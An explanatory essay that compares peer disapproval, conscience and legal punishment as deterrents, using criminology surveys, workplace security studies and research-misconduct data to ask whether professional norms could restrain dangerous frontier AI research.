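# Professional norms and formal enforcement as deterrents to dangerous AI capability research

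## What norms and formal enforcement are, and what counts as dangerous AI research

Societies restrain harmful conduct partly through law and partly through other people's disapproval. Scientific and technical occupations rely a good deal on disapproval. Many rules for researchers aren't in any statute, and colleagues enforce them by thinking less of anyone who ignores them. Some people hope this pressure could hold back research that might produce dangerous AI systems. Others want governments involved, including more than 1,200 AI company employees who asked the US government to help prepare a possible slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

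Does peer disapproval deter people more than punishment under written rules does, and could it slow frontier AI on its own, with no law behind it? Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that advances them. The surveys that measured both deterrents give mixed support to the common claim that peer disapproval is the stronger one.

### Norms and sanctions

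A norm is a group's rule about what its members may, must or must not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes such rules as informal, meaning that they can shape behaviour without being written down. People who adopt a norm usually follow it and also press others to follow it, through criticism, gossip, cold looks or ostracism. A professional norm is a shared expectation within an occupation about what its members may do, which they uphold by approving and disapproving of one another.

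Scientists have had norms of this sort for a long time. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) argued that scientists learn these norms from one another by precept and example, that sanctions reinforce them, and that each scientist absorbs them to some degree as a "scientific conscience". Nobody had codified the norms, so Merton inferred them from what scientists wrote and did, and from their indignation when somebody broke them.

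One norm on Merton's list holds that findings belong to the whole community, so scientists ought to publish them and secrecy is a breach. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, whom later commentators admired for his talent but called selfish for keeping important discoveries to himself. A scientist's only claim to a discovery is recognition, which comes with publication. A new norm against pursuing or publishing certain results therefore has to compete with an older one that rewards disclosure.

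Norms also depend on what people believe about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* attributes to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri the influential view that people prefer to conform if they expect others to conform too. A researcher who still thinks a project is wrong can therefore join it because they expect everyone else to do so.

Informal and formal sanctions hold norms and rules in place. An informal sanction is a penalty that other people impose without legal authority, such as withdrawing respect, refusing to collaborate or excluding someone. A formal sanction is a penalty that a body with authority imposes under written rules, such as a fine, a prison term, the loss of a grant or dismissal. Employers can impose both kinds. For example, a manager might informally sanction someone by no longer inviting them to meetings, and the company might formally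 sanction the same person by dismissing them under its written policy, without involving a court.

### Deterrence, conviction and inability

The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) defines deterrence as the crime prevention that results from the threat of punishment, and treats it as a theory of choice in which people weigh benefits against drawbacks. In *Conscience, Significant Others, and Rational Choice*, the criminologists Grasmick and Bursik (1990) use the word in its wider, everyday sense of refraining from something out of fear of the consequences, whoever imposes them. The wider sense is more useful for researchers because most of the consequences they face come from outside the courts.

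People also refrain from dangerous research for reasons other than fear, and some simply lack the means. A graduate student without the computing power to train a frontier model has not been deterred from training one. Criminologists make the same distinction when they study prisons. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, separates crimes that the threat of punishment discourages from crimes that offenders cannot commit because they are locked up, which is called incapacitation. The distinction matters for hard controls, meaning binding limits backed by monitoring and penalties, because a cap on computing power can stop even someone who does not fear the penalties.

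Others refrain because they would never consider the act. A biologist who finds weapons work unthinkable, for example, does not weigh the prison sentence. Situational action theory, a criminological account of rule-breaking, holds that people first pass their options through a "moral filter". As *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing* summarises the theory, self-control and outside deterrents matter only when the filter fails and breaking the rule looks like an acceptable option.

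Refusals made for different reasons look alike from the outside. Suppose three researchers turn down the same project, one because she fears for her reputation, one because she believes the work is wrong, and one because he lacks the skills. Someone who counted refusals would credit all three to the professional norm, but the norm caused only the first, and perhaps the second if it helped to form that researcher's belief.

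Guilt is hard to place in this division. Grasmick and Bursik treat it as a punishment that people impose on themselves and can foresee and weigh like a fine. They acknowledge that other researchers class moral belief as a form of control that involves no punishment. Both descriptions seem right for different people. Some are tempted but deterred because they expect to feel terrible afterwards, while others are never tempted and so have nothing to be deterred from. Both groups will say yes if a survey asks whether they would feel guilty, so that question can't distinguish them.

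Deterrence surveys use "shame" and "embarrassment" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. Shame is the guilt a person expects to feel whether or not anyone finds out, and embarrassment is the respect they expect to lose among people whose opinion they value.

### The expected cost of joining a risky project

A person who considers breaking a rule faces possible punishment from three sources: an authority (the state or an employer acting under written rules), other people, and their own conscience. Each punishment has a perceived certainty, which is how likely the person thinks it is, and a perceived severity, which is how bad the person thinks it would be. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How legal awareness shapes developers’ data compliance behavior*, used both measures in a survey of 351 Chinese software developers and defined them as subjective judgments. Perception matters because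 a penalty that nobody has heard of deters nobody, and the National Institute of Justice gives offenders' ignorance of the penalties as one reason why harsher sentences do so little to deter crime.

The standard way to combine certainty and severity, which Grasmick and Bursik took from the economics of crime, is to multiply them. Adding up the three sources gives

**Expected cost = (certainty × severity) of formal sanctions + (certainty × severity) of peer disapproval + (certainty × severity) of guilt**

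Because the formula multiplies certainty by severity, the severity of a sanction makes no difference to a person who is sure it will never arrive. The formula leaves out the speed of punishment, although Tyler (2024) ranks speed between certainty and severity in importance. Nagin observes that most modern theories leave speed out, partly because it is hard to measure.

To illustrate the formula, suppose that Ana is an AI researcher whose company offers her a place on a project to build a system that designs and runs its own AI experiments. She rates severity from 0 to 100, where 100 is the end of her career. The project lacks a legally required licence, and she estimates a 5% chance that the regulator will penalise her personally, with a severity of 80. She estimates a 60% chance that the colleagues she respects would think less of her, with a severity of 40, and a 50% chance that she would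 feel guilty, with a severity of 30. She values the pay and the interest of the work at 35 on the same scale.

| Source of cost | Project in the open | Project in secret |
|---|---|---|
| Formal sanction | 0.05 × 80 = 4 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 |
| Peer disapproval | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 40 = 2.4 |
| Guilt | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 |
| Total | 43 | 21.4 |

In the open, Ana declines because the expected loss of 43 exceeds the benefit of 35. Without her peers, the expected loss would be only 19, too low to deter her.

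Now suppose the company runs the project in secret. The certainty of disapproval then depends on both the chance that Ana's colleagues find out and the chance that they lose respect for her if they do. Grasmick and Bursik proposed separating the two after their own survey question had combined them. If Ana puts the chance of discovery at 10%, the peer term falls from 24 to 2.4. Her guilt does not change, because she will know what she did. Even on the table's generous assumption that the regulator sees as much of a secret project as of an open one, the total drops to 21.4 and Ana joins.

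The same asymmetry appears in survey wording. In *What Deters Crime?*, Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues (2016) asked respondents how likely their friends would be to find out about an offence. For conscience, they asked only how likely respondents would be to feel guilty.

Either of two changes to the numbers would keep Ana out of the secret project. First, inspections could raise the perceived chance of a penalty from 5% to 30%, which would raise the formal term to 24 and the total to 41.4, though real inspectors might not be able to achieve that inside a secret project. Second, Ana could be certain that she would feel guilty. Grasmick and Bursik suspected that people facing an actual choice know whether they would feel ashamed, and that the certainty is therefore usually 0 or 1. With little deterrence from peers or the law, Ana's decision depends almost entirely on her conscience. The total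 is 36.4 if she is sure that she would feel guilty, so she narrowly declines, but it is only 6.4 if she is sure that she would not.

The formula is a simplification, and crude in places. It covers only the drawbacks of doing something forbidden, as Grasmick and Bursik said of their own model, and leaves out why anyone wants to do it. That omission is serious for researchers. Ana's new teammates, for example, would know about the secret project and might admire her for joining, which would be a benefit that the formula doesn't count.

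The three terms also affect one another. Nagin points out that an arrest can bring censure from friends and family and a loss of standing, and that these informal consequences may be far worse than the formal penalty. Mann and colleagues found that legal sanctions deterred most where people expected to feel little guilt, which simply adding the terms together would not predict. So even when each term is measured well, it can be hard to say how much of a person's restraint comes from the law and how much from peers.

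### Dangerous capability research

Dangerous capability research means work intended to give AI systems abilities that could cause large-scale harm or let them escape human control. One example is training a model to break into computer networks unaided. The term also covers work to automate AI research, because a system that can do such research could speed up the development of the other abilities. Much of this work is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them.

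People disagree about which AI research counts as dangerous, and even advocates of strict limits leave the question open. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) works from a draft international agreement to halt the development of artificial superintelligence. The draft divides restricted research into controlled research, which inspectors would monitor, and banned research. Candidates for restriction include general-purpose capabilities research and possibly AI chip design. Methods for training models across many scattered computers might also qualify, since they would make the agreement harder to police. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance but declines to say which research the rules should cover.

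Dangerous research is hard to define partly because nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to. A definition based on intention, like the one above, would not cover a team that sets out to build a better coding assistant and ends up with something that can also attack networks, and a definition based on results would apply too late, once the system exists. Scher also notes that simple rules are easier to enforce. Inspectors could perhaps tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a new model or running an old one, but a ban on all new training would catch much harmless work, and most realistic definitions would be harder to check. People also disagree about how large the danger is, and that disagreement underlies all of these problems.

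A professional norm deters less when its boundary is unclear, because colleagues who cannot agree on whether a project is dangerous will not reliably disapprove of those who join it. If Ana thought the chance of losing their respect was 30% instead of 60%, the formula's peer term for the open project would fall to 12 and the total to 31, and she would join even though everyone could see her do it.

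Scher's estimates of how many people are in a position to do this work range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. Reputations can spread in a group that small, concentrated in a few companies.

Their work also needs computing power, though how much depends on the stage. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns but too few for any known method to detect reliably. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, though, and finding out which ones work at scale takes far more hardware. Researchers can therefore hide early work from colleagues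 and inspectors more easily than work at the frontier.

AI systems are taking over part of the work of AI research. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. Professional disapproval works on people with colleagues and careers. As AI systems do more of the research, a project needs fewer such people, so fewer can hinder it by refusing to take part.

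The effect of Ana's decision on the field depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else does the work that one person declines. Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes competitive pressure that makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down while its rivals continue. A sanction could deter most of the researchers it reaches and still leave the pace of frontier AI almost unchanged if the remaining researchers could do the work.

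## Surveys that compare peer disapproval with legal punishment

The claim that peers deter more than the law comes largely from surveys by criminologists. Since the 1970s, criminologists have asked people what they think would happen if they broke a rule, and whether they have broken it or expect to. Most of the surveys concern petty theft, marijuana, drunk driving and similar offences. Many respondents were students, and none of the surveys described here included questions about a researcher's colleagues.

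### Origins of the claim

*Sanction fear and the maintenance of social order* (Tittle, 1977) and *Formal and Informal Sanctions* (Anderson, Chiricos and Waldo, 1977) both compared fear of the law with fear of other people's reactions. *Perceived Risk and Social Control* (Paternoster, Saltzman and colleagues, 1983) cited the two papers as evidence that informal sanctions do more than formal ones to make people conform.

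*The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity* (Paternoster and Iovanni, 1986) summarises a 1980 book in which Tittle returned to the subject. Respondents rated how upset they would be if people close to them knew about an offence, and how upset they would be if they went to jail for it. Expected loss of respect was the best predictor of whether people thought they would offend. Once Tittle controlled for it, fear of jail had almost no effect. Tittle concluded that social control was "rooted almost completely in informal sanctioning".

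Researchers were still working out how to measure the legal threat. Anderson and colleagues gauged severity by asking respondents to estimate the maximum prison sentence in Florida for a first offence of marijuana possession. This tests legal knowledge more than fear, since a person can know the maximum and feel sure that no judge would impose it. If a survey measures disapproval well and the legal threat badly, disapproval will look like the stronger deterrent even if it isn't.

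Paternoster and Iovanni cite a survey, taken from a book by Zimring and Hawkins, in which British youths were asked what they thought would be the most important consequence of an arrest. Only 10% chose the punishment itself, while 68% chose trouble with family or peers and 22% chose the chance of losing their job.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Every consequence on the list follows from an arrest, so the 68% were describing disapproval that depends on police action. Their category also combines parents with friends. Dismissal can be a formal sanction, so some of the 22% may belong with legal punishment. The youths were also ranking their worries, which may not be what keeps them from offending.

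### The legal threat among high-school students

By the mid-1980s criminologists had a puzzle about severity. Harsher expected punishment ought to deter people, yet only two of twelve earlier studies had found that it did. Harold Grasmick and George Bryjak blamed the questions. Earlier surveys had assumed that everyone ranks penalties alike, for instance that everyone fears jail more than a fine. Grasmick and Bryjak asked people to imagine the punishment they would receive and to rate how big a problem it would create for their lives. With this wording they found a correlation of −0.27 between perceived severity and past offending. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

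Paternoster and Iovanni suspected that the new question measured two fears at once. Someone might call a conviction a very big problem because of the fine or the loneliness of jail, or because of the damage to their career and friendships. If a survey combines the two, researchers will attribute to legal punishment some deterrence that comes from other people's reactions.

To separate them, Paternoster and Iovanni surveyed tenth-grade students at nine high schools in a city in the southeastern United States in autumn 1981, and again a year later. Their analysis covers 1,173 students. In the first round, they estimated how likely the police were to catch them for petty theft, vandalism, under-age drinking and marijuana use, and answered Grasmick and Bryjak's question about severity. They also said how much an arrest would hurt their chances of having good friends, a good education and a good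 job. In the second round, they reported how often they had committed each offence during the year.

Students who expected worse legal punishment went on to offend slightly less, with a correlation of −0.19. The correlation between the perceived likelihood of being caught by the police and later offending was −0.27. When Paternoster and Iovanni controlled for the expected loss of friends, the severity correlation shrank to −0.07. Controlling for expected damage to education as well brought it to −0.05. Controlling for damage to job prospects made little difference, perhaps because most of the students expected to go to college first.

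They also checked whether severity mattered more to students who thought they were likely to be caught, as the expected-cost formula implies by multiplying certainty by severity. It did not, and when they split the students into four groups by perceived certainty, the correlation was strongest, at −0.23, in the second-lowest group.

A fuller model added parents, school, moral beliefs and friends' own offending. The right-hand column below gives standardized coefficients for the main predictors. Each coefficient is the number of standard deviations by which offending changes when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

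| Predictor in the first year | Correlation with later offending | Coefficient in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' own offending | 0.52 | 0.300 |
| Belief that the acts are wrong | −0.43 | −0.168 |
| Parents' supervision | −0.40 | −0.149 |
| Loss of friends after an arrest | −0.38 | −0.087 |
| Damage to education after an arrest | −0.24 | −0.045 |
| Damage to job prospects after an arrest | −0.13 | 0.047 |
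| Certainty that the police would catch them | −0.27 | −0.008 |
| Severity of the punishment | −0.19 | 0.021 |

Neither the certainty nor the severity of legal punishment had a detectable effect of its own. This supports the claim that informal control outweighs the law, as Paternoster and Iovanni conclude. The results give weaker support for the importance of peer disapproval in particular, because the coefficient for losing friends, though statistically significant, was less than a third the size of the coefficient for friends' own offending.

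Friends' behavior is not a sanction. A student whose friends shoplift may copy them, learn from them that shops rarely catch anyone, or have chosen them because they shared the habit. The model did not control for the students' own earlier offending, which correlated at 0.67 with their later offending, so some of the apparent influence of friends probably reflects the students' own habits.

Paternoster and Iovanni warned against applying their result to serious crime, because the offences they studied were minor, the police rarely detected them and the penalties were light. They thought the law might do more to deter planned crimes, such as burglary or drug trafficking. Training a dangerous AI model takes a great deal of planning, so the students' answers are a poor guide to how well the law would deter it.

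The 1983 study by Paternoster and colleagues is better evidence that disapproval itself matters. In 1975 the researchers interviewed 300 randomly chosen first-year students at an American state university about five offences, including theft, vandalism and writing bad cheques. They asked each student, without mentioning arrest, how strongly the student's mother, father, best friend and boyfriend or girlfriend would disapprove if the student committed each offence.

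A year later, students who had expected more disapproval had offended less. The standardized coefficient was −0.167 after controls for past offending, moral beliefs and several other factors. The coefficient for the perceived risk of arrest was small and positive, at 0.058, whereas deterrence would make it negative. Past offending was a stronger predictor than either, at 0.381. But half of the people whose disapproval the survey asked about were parents, and few adults care as much about a colleague's opinion as an eighteen-year-old does about a parent's.

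### Adults in Oklahoma City

Grasmick and Bursik surveyed adults and got a different result. In 1985 their team interviewed 360 residents of Oklahoma City and asked whether they expected to commit each of three offences in future. Respondents marked their answers on a sheet that the interviewer did not see. About 17% expected to cheat on their taxes, 8% to steal something worth less than $20, and 28% to drive after drinking a moderate amount.

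For each offence, respondents rated on a four-point scale whether they would feel guilty, whether most of the people whose opinions they valued would lose respect for them, and whether they would get caught. They then rated on a five-point scale how big a problem each consequence would be. Multiplying the two ratings gave each consequence a score between 1 and 20. On average, respondents rated guilt as the most certain consequence and legal punishment as the most severe.

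The statistical model controlled for sex, age, education and whether the person had committed the offence in the past five years. The coefficient for each threat is the change in the log-odds of intending to offend when that threat rises by one standard deviation, so a more negative coefficient means stronger deterrence.

| Offence | Shame | Embarrassment | Legal sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cheating | −1.007 | −0.225 (not significant) | −0.591 |
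| Petty theft | −0.690 | 0.368 (not significant) | −0.929 |
| Drunk driving | −0.875 | −0.365 (not significant) | −0.621 |

A coefficient of −1.007 corresponds to a reduction of about 63% in the odds of intending to offend, and one of −0.591 to a reduction of about 45%. With everything else near the middle of its range, the model predicted a 37% chance of intending to drive drunk for a person who saw the least possible legal threat and a 4.5% chance for a person who saw the greatest. For shame, the predicted chances were 39% and 4%.

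Shame was the strongest deterrent to tax cheating and drunk driving, and legal punishment was the strongest deterrent to theft. Embarrassment was the weakest for all three. Its coefficient for theft was positive, which would mean that people who expected to lose respect were more inclined to steal, but that could easily be chance.

Grasmick and Bursik found the result for embarrassment awkward, because earlier studies had given other people a large role. When they looked at embarrassment alone, its correlations with intention to offend ranged from −0.15 to −0.43. The relationship faded only when they added shame, legal sanctions and the other variables to the model, possibly because people who expect to feel ashamed also expect others to think less of them, which makes the two effects hard to separate. For drunk driving, the correlation between shame and embarrassment was 0.63.

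The authors rejected that explanation. The three threats were about equally correlated with one another for each offence, and shame and legal sanctions still had significant effects. The one unusually high correlation was for drunk driving, where embarrassment came closest to having an effect. This reasonably answers the statistical worry but leaves a causal one, because people learn much of what they feel guilty about from those around them. If a man has come to despise drunk drivers because his friends do, his restraint appears in the model as an effect of shame, not of his friends' disapproval.

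Surveys may understate the law's effect in the same way. *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence* uses the term "normative validation" for cases where the threat of punishment strengthens a person's own condemnation of the act.

A non-significant coefficient also does not show that the effect is zero. The published significance levels imply a plausible range for the embarrassment coefficient of about −0.9 to 0.2 for drunk driving and about −0.9 to 0.4 for tax cheating. Both ranges include the coefficient for legal sanctions. Theft is the only offense for which the survey gives fairly firm evidence that legal sanctions deter more than embarrassment, and only about 27 people in the sample said that they would steal.

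### Why the surveys disagree

Age may explain part of the difference, since adolescents may care more than adults about what others think. Grasmick and Bursik suggested this, citing Williams and Hawkins's 1989 study of wife assault. The adult men in that study were deterred by the damage an arrest would do to their self-image, but not by the disapproval it would bring. The legal penalties also differed. A court can fine or jail an adult for drunk driving, but a sixteen-year-old caught with marijuana in 1981 may have had little to fear from the courts.

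The wording of the questions probably matters as much. An arrest has social consequences, and the two main surveys classified them differently. Paternoster and Iovanni asked how an arrest would affect friendships and treated the answer as an informal sanction. In their Oklahoma survey, Grasmick and Bursik counted social consequences as part of the legal sanction, because they asked how big a problem a court's punishment would create for the respondent's life. Paternoster and Iovanni had criticised this wording four years earlier for mixing legal and informal sanctions. Grasmick and Bursik's measure of embarrassment covered only respect lost through the offence itself.

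So the high-school survey probably overstated how much peer disapproval deters people without the law, and the Oklahoma survey probably overstated the deterrent effect of legal punishment alone. The disputed consequence, losing friends over a conviction, matters a good deal for AI research because nobody can be convicted for joining a project that no law forbids.

Researchers also disagreed about when to ask the questions. Comparing present fears with past conduct in a single survey can get the causation backwards, because people who shoplift and get away with it learn that shops seldom catch anyone. Paternoster and colleagues could measure this because they had interviewed the same students twice. The perceived risk of arrest had a correlation of −0.33 with offences the students had already committed, which researchers using a single survey would have reported as deterrence, but only −0.18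 with offences in the following year.

Researchers who interview people twice can measure fears before behavior, but they must assume that those fears stay the same between interviews. Paternoster and Iovanni themselves cited evidence that perceptions of punishment shift within six months, so a student's fears in September may have little bearing on what the student does in May.

This problem affects some deterrents more than others. Grasmick and Bursik expected moral beliefs and fear of parents' reactions to change slowly, and the perceived risk of arrest to change quickly. A survey repeated after a year would then detect the effects of conscience and family but miss some of the effect of law. Informal sanctions could therefore appear stronger than legal ones even if they were not.

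Grasmick and Bursik's own solution was to measure present fears and present intentions together, while controlling for past offences. But people don't always do what they say they intend to do. A respondent who wants to look decent may also report both a strong conscience and no plans to steal, which would exaggerate the effect of shame. The hidden answer sheet should have reduced this bias, but it can't have stopped people from judging themselves too favourably.

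Other researchers describe a specific situation, such as a drive home after drinking, and ask what the respondent would do. In *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, Nagin (1998) favoured these scenarios because the risk of arrest depends so much on circumstances, but acknowledged that the link between intentions and behaviour "remains problematic".

Nagin's review found that single surveys and scenario studies consistently linked a higher perceived risk of punishment with less offending or weaker intentions to offend. Only the repeated surveys had failed to find this link. In 1993 Nagin and Paternoster reanalysed data from Paternoster's earlier repeated surveys and found clear signs of deterrence there too. The reanalysis carries extra weight because Paternoster's earlier papers had made much of the case against legal deterrence. It undermines the view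 that legal threats do nothing, but it doesn't show that they deter more than peer disapproval does.

The effects are modest. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. In the high-school survey, the certainty of being caught explained about 7% of the variation in later offending before any controls, and the expected loss of friends explained about 14%.

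Meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies, do not remove these difficulties. Two examples are *The Empirical Status of Deterrence Theory* (Pratt, Cullen and colleagues, 2006) and *Is Deterrence Effective?* (Dolling, Entorf and colleagues, 2009). Dolling and colleagues reviewed 700 studies and found that the research method influenced the results. An average for "informal sanctions" would also combine questions about disapproval with questions about arrest, unless the analysts had separated them.

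### Conscience, law and peers as separate deterrents

Conscience is the most consistent predictor of the three. Moral belief was among the stronger predictors in the high-school survey, and shame deterred adults from all three offences in Oklahoma City. In *Shame and Rational Choice in Offending Decisions*, Tibbetts (1997) had university students read scenarios about drunk driving and shoplifting. Students who expected to feel ashamed even if nobody found out were less inclined to commit either offence. Expecting to feel ashamed because others found out reduced only the intention to shoplift.

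However, students who were prone to shame in general were more inclined to commit both offences. People seem to be deterred by expecting to feel bad about a particular act, so an anxious or self-critical temperament is no safeguard. For this to deter dangerous research, a scientist would have to regard the specific project as wrong.

Two surveys about littering suggest that people's consciences can change over a few years. Grasmick, Bursik and Kinsey (1991), in *Shame and Embarrassment as Deterrents to Noncompliance with the Law*, compared the answers of Oklahoma City residents before and after an anti-littering campaign that appealed to conscience and community pride. They interviewed 346 adults in 1982, five years before the campaign began, and a different sample of 324 in 1989, two years after.

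| Response | 1982 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed that they would feel guilty if they littered | 37% | 67% |
| Definitely expected to lose others' respect if they littered | 8% | 21% |
| Would probably litter in future | 39% | 31% |

The share of people who felt guilty about littering rose by 30 percentage points, but the share who expected to litter fell by only 8. Many of those who began to feel guilty either had not been littering or meant to continue. There was no comparison city, so nobody can say how much of the change the campaign caused, because attitudes to litter may have been shifting elsewhere too.

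The comparison does show that guilt can become common while few people expect others to enforce the norm. In 1989 two-thirds of residents strongly agreed that they would feel guilty if they littered, but only a fifth were sure that they would lose respect for it. If AI researchers are similar, a survey in which most of them call a project wrong would not show that they expect to lose respect for joining it.

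Legal punishment deters less consistently, and its effect seems to depend on who faces it. Grasmick and Bursik found that it deterred adults in Oklahoma City even after they controlled for shame and embarrassment. They suspected that a penalty has to reach some threshold before it matters, which would explain why the law deterred adults, who faced the courts, but not teenagers, who faced little punishment. Perhaps adults would also ignore the law if the penalty were as small as a parking fine.

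In *The Influence of Formal and Informal Sanctions on Offending*, Heitkamp and Mowen (2024) analysed data from Pathways to Desistance, a project that followed young people who had committed serious offences. Those who expected more formal or informal sanctions offended less. The strength of this relationship varied with legal cynicism (distrust of the law and the people who enforce it) for formal sanctions but not for informal ones. Disapproval may therefore still deter people whose distrust of the authorities makes legal threats unreliable.

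The evidence on peers is the most mixed. Disapproval had a modest effect on college students in 1975 and a smaller one on high-school students, but Grasmick and Bursik detected no effect among adults. A survey of Oklahoma hunters suggests that age alone doesn't explain the difference. *Comparing Shame and Embarrassment to Traditional Deterrents to Hunting Violations* reports that hunters who expected strong shame and embarrassment said they were less likely to break hunting rules in future, while none of five legal sanctions was significantly related to their intentions. Hunters often know one another and share a code, which makes them more like a profession than a random sample of a city's residents. But shame and embarrassment tend to go together, so the result could be due to conscience rather than peers.

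*Perceived Formal and Informal Sanctions in Deterring Cybercrime in a College Sample* (2021) surveyed American college students about digital piracy, hacking and online harassment. Students who expected formal sanctions were less likely to pirate software, crack passwords or get into other people's accounts. Once the researchers controlled for expected informal sanctions and for having friends who committed these offences, expecting formal sanctions no longer predicted any of them.

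The controls combined what friends would think with what friends did, so this result may not show that peer disapproval deters people more than the law does. In the high-school survey, friends' conduct had more than three times the effect of the fear of losing those friends. If AI researchers respond in the same way, a researcher deciding whether to join a dangerous project may be influenced more by colleagues who have already joined than by those who would disapprove.

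## What deters scientists, employees and companies

AI researchers are employees, and many are scientists, so studies of employees and scientists are a better guide to their behaviour than surveys of teenagers or motorists. The results conflict. Informal controls seem to do more than formal ones to make employees follow security rules, but academics who ranked the causes of research misconduct put weak penalties and a low chance of investigation near the top.

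### Employees and security rules

The largest comparison, *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, combined 183 independent studies of whether employees follow their organisation's rules for protecting computers and data, such as those about passwords and suspicious emails. Informal controls were generally more effective than formal ones, and their effect varied little between settings. The effect of formal controls depended on national culture, how specific the policy was and how researchers had measured behaviour.

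Liu and colleagues divide informal control into clan control and self-control, both terms from management research. Clan control is the influence of a work group's shared values and expectations. For example, an employee locks her screen because everyone on her team does and would think it careless not to. Self-control here means that employees set their own standards and check their conduct against them.

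Clan control includes agreeing with colleagues and learning from them as well as fearing their disapproval, and self-control is closer to conscience than to peer disapproval. Formal control also covers more than punishment. An earlier paper, Liu, Zhang and Zhang's *Validating a Control-Based Model of Information Security Policy Compliance*, lists deterrence, rewards and monitoring as formal controls, so a bonus for good security habits would count as one. The meta-analysis therefore supports informal control in a broad sense, but it is weaker evidence on whether disapproval deters people more than punishment does.

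Threats of punishment can also backfire. *Informal Controls Outperform Formal Controls in Organizational Information Security Management* (University of Jyväskylä, 2026) summarises doctoral research by Jing Liu, who found that such threats made employees more inclined to give in but also more inclined to resist. Giving in was associated with better compliance, and resisting with worse. Threats of punishment provoked less resistance among employees who thought the policy legitimate. Awareness of security threats to the organisation instead strengthened employees' commitment, and committed employees both complied and did more than the rules required.

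Employers in these workplaces want their staff to follow the security policy, and most colleagues probably do too. An AI company, however, may want its staff to do dangerous capability research. In that case, a close-knit team with strong shared values would draw its members towards the project, and clan control would work against restraint.

### What academics think drives misconduct

Research misconduct usually means fabricating or falsifying data, or plagiarising. Questionable research practices are lesser breaches, such as citing only the papers that support one's own findings.

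Paul Burke and colleagues at two Australian universities studied the causes of misconduct with a discrete choice experiment, a method more common in economics and consumer research. The method makes respondents trade one factor against another, whereas in an ordinary survey they can rate every factor as important and tend to do so. For example, an investigation might be unlikely in one situation but lead to dismissal, and likely in another but lead only to a warning. Respondents choose the situation in which misconduct seems more likely. By varying the features systematically across many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affected the responses.

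Burke's team tested 11 factors. According to the University of Technology Sydney, academics thought misconduct much more likely when penalties were weak, when an investigation was unlikely and when the misconduct seemed to do little harm. Research complexity, expert involvement and formal training mattered least. The university puts the sample at more than 900 researchers in Australia, the United States and Europe, while Times Higher Education's *Compliance ‘more important than education’ on research ethics* (2026) puts it at about 750.

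The ranking changed with seniority. Experienced researchers gave the most weight to penalties and the likelihood of investigation. Burke thought this was because they already know what is appropriate, so another ethics workshop would be pointless. Early-career researchers responded most to seeing senior academics behave badly. Mid-career researchers in science and technology emphasised peer pressure, mentoring and the perceived impact of the misconduct.

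This is good evidence that academics take formal enforcement seriously, but it doesn't show that they fear it more than their colleagues' disapproval. Peer pressure to cut corners differs from the prospect of losing respect for cutting them. The weights in any such experiment also depend on the range of options. Penalties will look more important when the options are a warning and dismissal than when they are two mild reprimands.

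American academics gave a similar answer when asked more directly. Another team asked 613 faculty members at leading research universities how well various remedies for misconduct would work. Formal sanctions received the most support, ahead of alternatives that included peer pressure, ethics training and relief from job strain. These are opinions, though, and academics who have never been tempted to invent data may misjudge what would stop someone who has been.

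### What academics report about themselves

In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) asked academics in the Netherlands about their own conduct over the previous three years. About 51% of the 6,813 respondents, who came from every discipline, reported frequently engaging in at least one of 11 questionable practices. An estimated 8.3% had fabricated or falsified research at least once.

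Few people will admit to fraud, even in an anonymous survey, so the team used the randomised response method to ask about it. In a typical version, respondents privately roll a die and must answer "yes" on certain rolls, whatever the truth is. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but the researchers know how often the die forces a "yes", so they can estimate how many people in the sample committed fraud. The forced answers make these estimates less precise.

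The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each ratio is the number by which the odds of misbehaving are multiplied when a factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. A ratio below 1 means less misbehaviour.

| Factor | Frequent questionable practices | Fabrication or falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own commitment to scientific norms | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) | 0.79 (0.63–1.00) |
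| Belief that colleagues follow those norms | 0.91 (0.86–0.97) | 1.20 (0.85–1.65) |
| Expectation that collaborators would detect breaches | 0.99 (0.93–1.06) | 0.96 (0.63–1.48) |
| Expectation that reviewers would detect breaches | 0.99 (0.93–1.06) | 0.63 (0.44–0.88) |
| Pressure to publish | 1.22 (1.14–1.30) | 1.09 (0.75–1.59) |

Academics who expected reviewers to catch breaches reported less fraud. An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower the average rate from 8.3% to about 5.4%. The same expectation had no detectable relationship with questionable practices. The pattern seems to reverse for colleagues' conduct, since respondents who thought their colleagues followed the norms reported fewer questionable practices but not less fraud. This reversal is uncertain because the interval for fraud includes the ratio for questionable practices.

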